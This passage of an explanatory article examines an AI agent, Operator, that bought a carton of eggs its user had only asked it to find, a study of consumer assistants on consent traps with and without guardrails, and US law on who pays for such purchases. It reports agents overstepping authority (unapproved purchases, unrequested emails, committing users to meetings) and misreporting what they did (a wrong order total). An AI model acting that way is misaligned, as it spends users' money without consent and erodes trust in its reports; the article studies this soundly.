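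The evidence for that is thin because it comes from the agent, which in the same conversation wrongly suggested that it had misread a line for eggs on the list. Smith corrected this at once, and Landymore reports no objection from him to the remark about the checkout, so the agent's version is probably right. If so, a person can complete the final step and still buy something nobody wanted. A grocery cart with dozens of lines is hard to check, but Fowler could easily have refused a request to approve one carton of eggs for $31.43.

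### Does an enforced check work better?

OpenAI never published a comparison of Operator with and without an enforced check. The nearest evidence is a test that the company Wajo AI ran on its own personal assistant, Fo. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used a simulated world of businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines. Another AI model played the user and answered the assistant's questions.

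The main safety test had 60 traps, situations that tempted an assistant to do something the user had not agreed to. In matched controls, one detail was changed to make acting correct, so an assistant could not score well by refusing everything. The researchers tested three models with only basic instructions, then Fo with and without its guardrails, checks that run before an action takes effect. All the systems had the same tools and attempted each task three times. Without its guardrails, Fo still had its detailed instructions but relied on the model to follow them.

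| System | Trap runs with a violation | Clear harms on rereading | User replies per trap run | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 72 of 175 (41%) | 34 | 0.50 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 of 169 (28%) | 27 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 of 174 (25%) | 15 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Fo without guardrails | 20 of 173 (12%) | 5 | 0.77 | 93% |
| Fo with guardrails | 10 of 172 (6%) | 0 | 0.82 | 91% |

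In the transcripts, Fo still decided to send much the same unrequested emails with guardrails as without them, but the guardrails held the emails back until Fo had asked the user. Where no guardrail covered a situation, such as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf, Fo committed the user as readily as it did without guardrails.

The numbers support enforcement less strongly than the transcripts do. Most of the improvement over the basic models was present without the guardrails. The guardrails added about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 13.9, so their effect could be due to chance. Wajo also designed both the test and the product, and an assistant will tend to do well on a test designed by its own builders, who know which mistakes matter to them.

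Fo's caution took up some of its user's attention. On the traps, the simulated user replied to Fo about twice as often as to Claude Opus 5.5. On the controls, where there was nothing to prevent, it replied to Fo 0.42 times per run and to Claude Opus 5.5 0.16 times. Reply counts only roughly measure how many questions the agents asked, because the simulated user also answered reports. The guardrails added only 0.05 replies per trap run, so most of the difference existed without them.

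Most of the traps concerned messages, privacy and commitments, and only three of the 60 were about overspending. But some of the message traps resemble Fowler's request. For example, a user might ask the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft, which suggests sending it to her but doesn't clearly authorise that. On traps about contacting people only when asked, Claude Opus 5.5 overstepped in 22 of 69 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 of 69. So ambiguous requests were still a problem for much newer models than Operator's, at least when they had little more than basic instructions.

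The evidence for guardrails at the checkout is mixed. In the three overspending traps, Fo with guardrails never exceeded the approved amount in nine runs, while every other system exceeded it in three of nine. Nine runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 28%. Olieslagers and colleagues also placed 28 hazards, 24 of them about spending, inside longer errands. In those errands, Fo committed 5 violations in 83 runs with its guardrails and 4 in 83 without them.

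The assistants' behavior at checkout is more informative than these small counts. When shipping costs pushed a total over budget, the basic model paid and told the user afterwards, as Operator did with the eggs. Fo, which had the same tools but fuller instructions, tended to stop before paying. In a simulated shop where the user had asked for a set of candles, Claude Opus 5.5 pressed "Buy Now" and then reported that the button had placed the order immediately, "with no review screen". The user wanted the candles and the order was within budget, but the model had missed a discount code on the cart page and paid $62.00 instead of $52.70. This makes it more plausible that Operator bought the eggs by pressing a button it took for an intermediate step, though Instacart's checkout may have worked differently.

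### Which precautions would have stopped the eggs?

Removing the saved card would almost certainly have prevented the purchase. If Fowler had deleted his cards from the grocery accounts before logging in, Operator could still have compared prices, but it would have had no card number to enter in the payment form. The drawback is having to type in the card for every order, which takes away some of the convenience that people want from an agent.

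**A spending cap** would have helped only if Fowler had set it low enough. A $35 cap would have let the $31.43 order through, because a cap limits the size of a purchase regardless of whether anyone wanted it. A $20 cap on the goods alone would have allowed the $13.19 carton, but a $20 cap on the total, including fees, would have blocked it. The grading rules in the Wajo study count fees and add up all purchases within a task, which is safer. Under those rules, a $35 cap would at least have prevented a second order of the same size, and Fowler did worry that Operator might keep buying.

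It also matters who applies the cap. If Operator believed its own figure of $19.68 at the checkout, it would have judged the order to be within a $25 cap. A card company applying the same cap would have seen a charge of $31.43 and declined it.

A payment credential limited to one approved purchase, such as a ChatGPT Wallet token, would have stopped the order if the account held no other card. Fixing the amount as well would guard against a wrong price. If Fowler had approved $19.68, a charge of $31.43 would have failed. Grocery totals often change after checkout because of substitutions and items sold by weight, so a workable limit would have to allow a somewhat higher total.

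Fowler's only precaution was a card alert, and it worked. It reached him within minutes and did not depend on Operator detecting or reporting its mistake. But it could not prevent the charge, and because delivery was fast, he had little time to cancel.

A receipt from the merchant would not have prevented the purchase either, but it would have shown the correct price. An agent that misreads a checkout page will probably repeat the error in its summary. The Wajo researchers avoided this problem by grading purchases against the simulated shops' records, and a user can similarly check a purchase against an emailed receipt or a card statement.

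### Who pays when an agent buys by mistake?

In the United States, the user probably bears the loss at first when an AI agent buys something without asking. The vendor Chargeflow found no US law in force as of November 2026 that was written for this situation. Who bears the loss depends on older rules about contracts and cards, and how those rules apply to a person's own AI agent is partly unsettled.

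The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, defines "electronic agent" broadly enough that Operator could count as one. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did, so Fowler's absence from his desk would not by itself cancel the order with the shop.

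Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report the error, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. A contract cannot remove this right. The typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated site with no confirmation screen.

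Lawyers disagree about whether the section covers an error by the buyer's own agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read it as letting customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no chance to catch the mistake, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. On that reading, Operator's missing confirmation would help Fowler. But the section refers to an error by the individual and to the agent of another person, which suggests that it doesn't cover errors by the buyer's own agent. According to the comments published with the Act, the provision covers only human error, and errors by an electronic agent fall mainly under the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood call the implications "largely untested".

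The law of mistake would probably not help Fowler much. When only one side is mistaken, that side usually has to show that the other knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be extremely unfair. An order for one carton of eggs from a customer's own account would have given Instacart little reason to suspect a mistake.

Fowler paid by credit card, so he might instead have disputed the charge with his card company. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* sets out the federal rule, which the US consumer finance regulator publishes with official comments. Unauthorised use means use by "a person" who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Fowler would have run into several difficulties:

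- Operator is software, and the rule refers to a person.
- He received the eggs, which may count as a benefit.
- A cardholder who lets someone make card purchases is liable if that person goes too far, unless the cardholder has already told the card company to stop accepting them.

It is unclear whether the CFPB comment covers Operator's purchase. The comment gives family members and coworkers as examples, and it assumes that the cardholder granted some authority to buy. Fowler gave Operator access to accounts with saved cards but asked it only to find eggs. If the purchase did count as unauthorised, the usual $50 limit on his liability would not have helped, because the whole bill was less than $50. Another comment might have helped, since it rules out any liability when someone without authority orders online using only the card's details.

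*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" against the user, who is responsible after handing credentials to a person or an AI. Debit cards fall under a different federal rule, Regulation E, which Goodwin reads the same way. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), however, warns banks that purchases by AI agents could greatly increase their liability under Regulation E. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming but regulation meant for humans will slow it* (2026) finds no clear framework in the regulation for an agent that violates its user's instructions.

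Credit card customers can also dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects shops to bear most of those losses in practice. Fowler would have had a better claim if he had refused the eggs at the door, but the shop could have answered that it delivered exactly what his account had ordered.

Goodwin regards disputes between users and the companies that provide their agents, such as OpenAI, as unresolved, with the outcome depending on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A user in Fowler's position could point to OpenAI's promise that Operator would ask first, but the company would hold the most useful records. The law on human agents offers limited help. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), which cites the egg order as an example of an erroneous purchase, notes that a human agent who exceeds their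 authority can become personally liable for the deal. Software cannot pay damages or be deterred by them, and Desai and Riedl expect its providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation.

Card companies may settle some of these cases privately. American Express said in April 2026 that it would protect customers against charges caused by AI agent errors. The protection would apply when a customer authorises a registered agent to make a purchase and the agent sends the company proof of what the customer intended to buy. Fowler had authorised only a search, so the protection would probably not cover an order like his.
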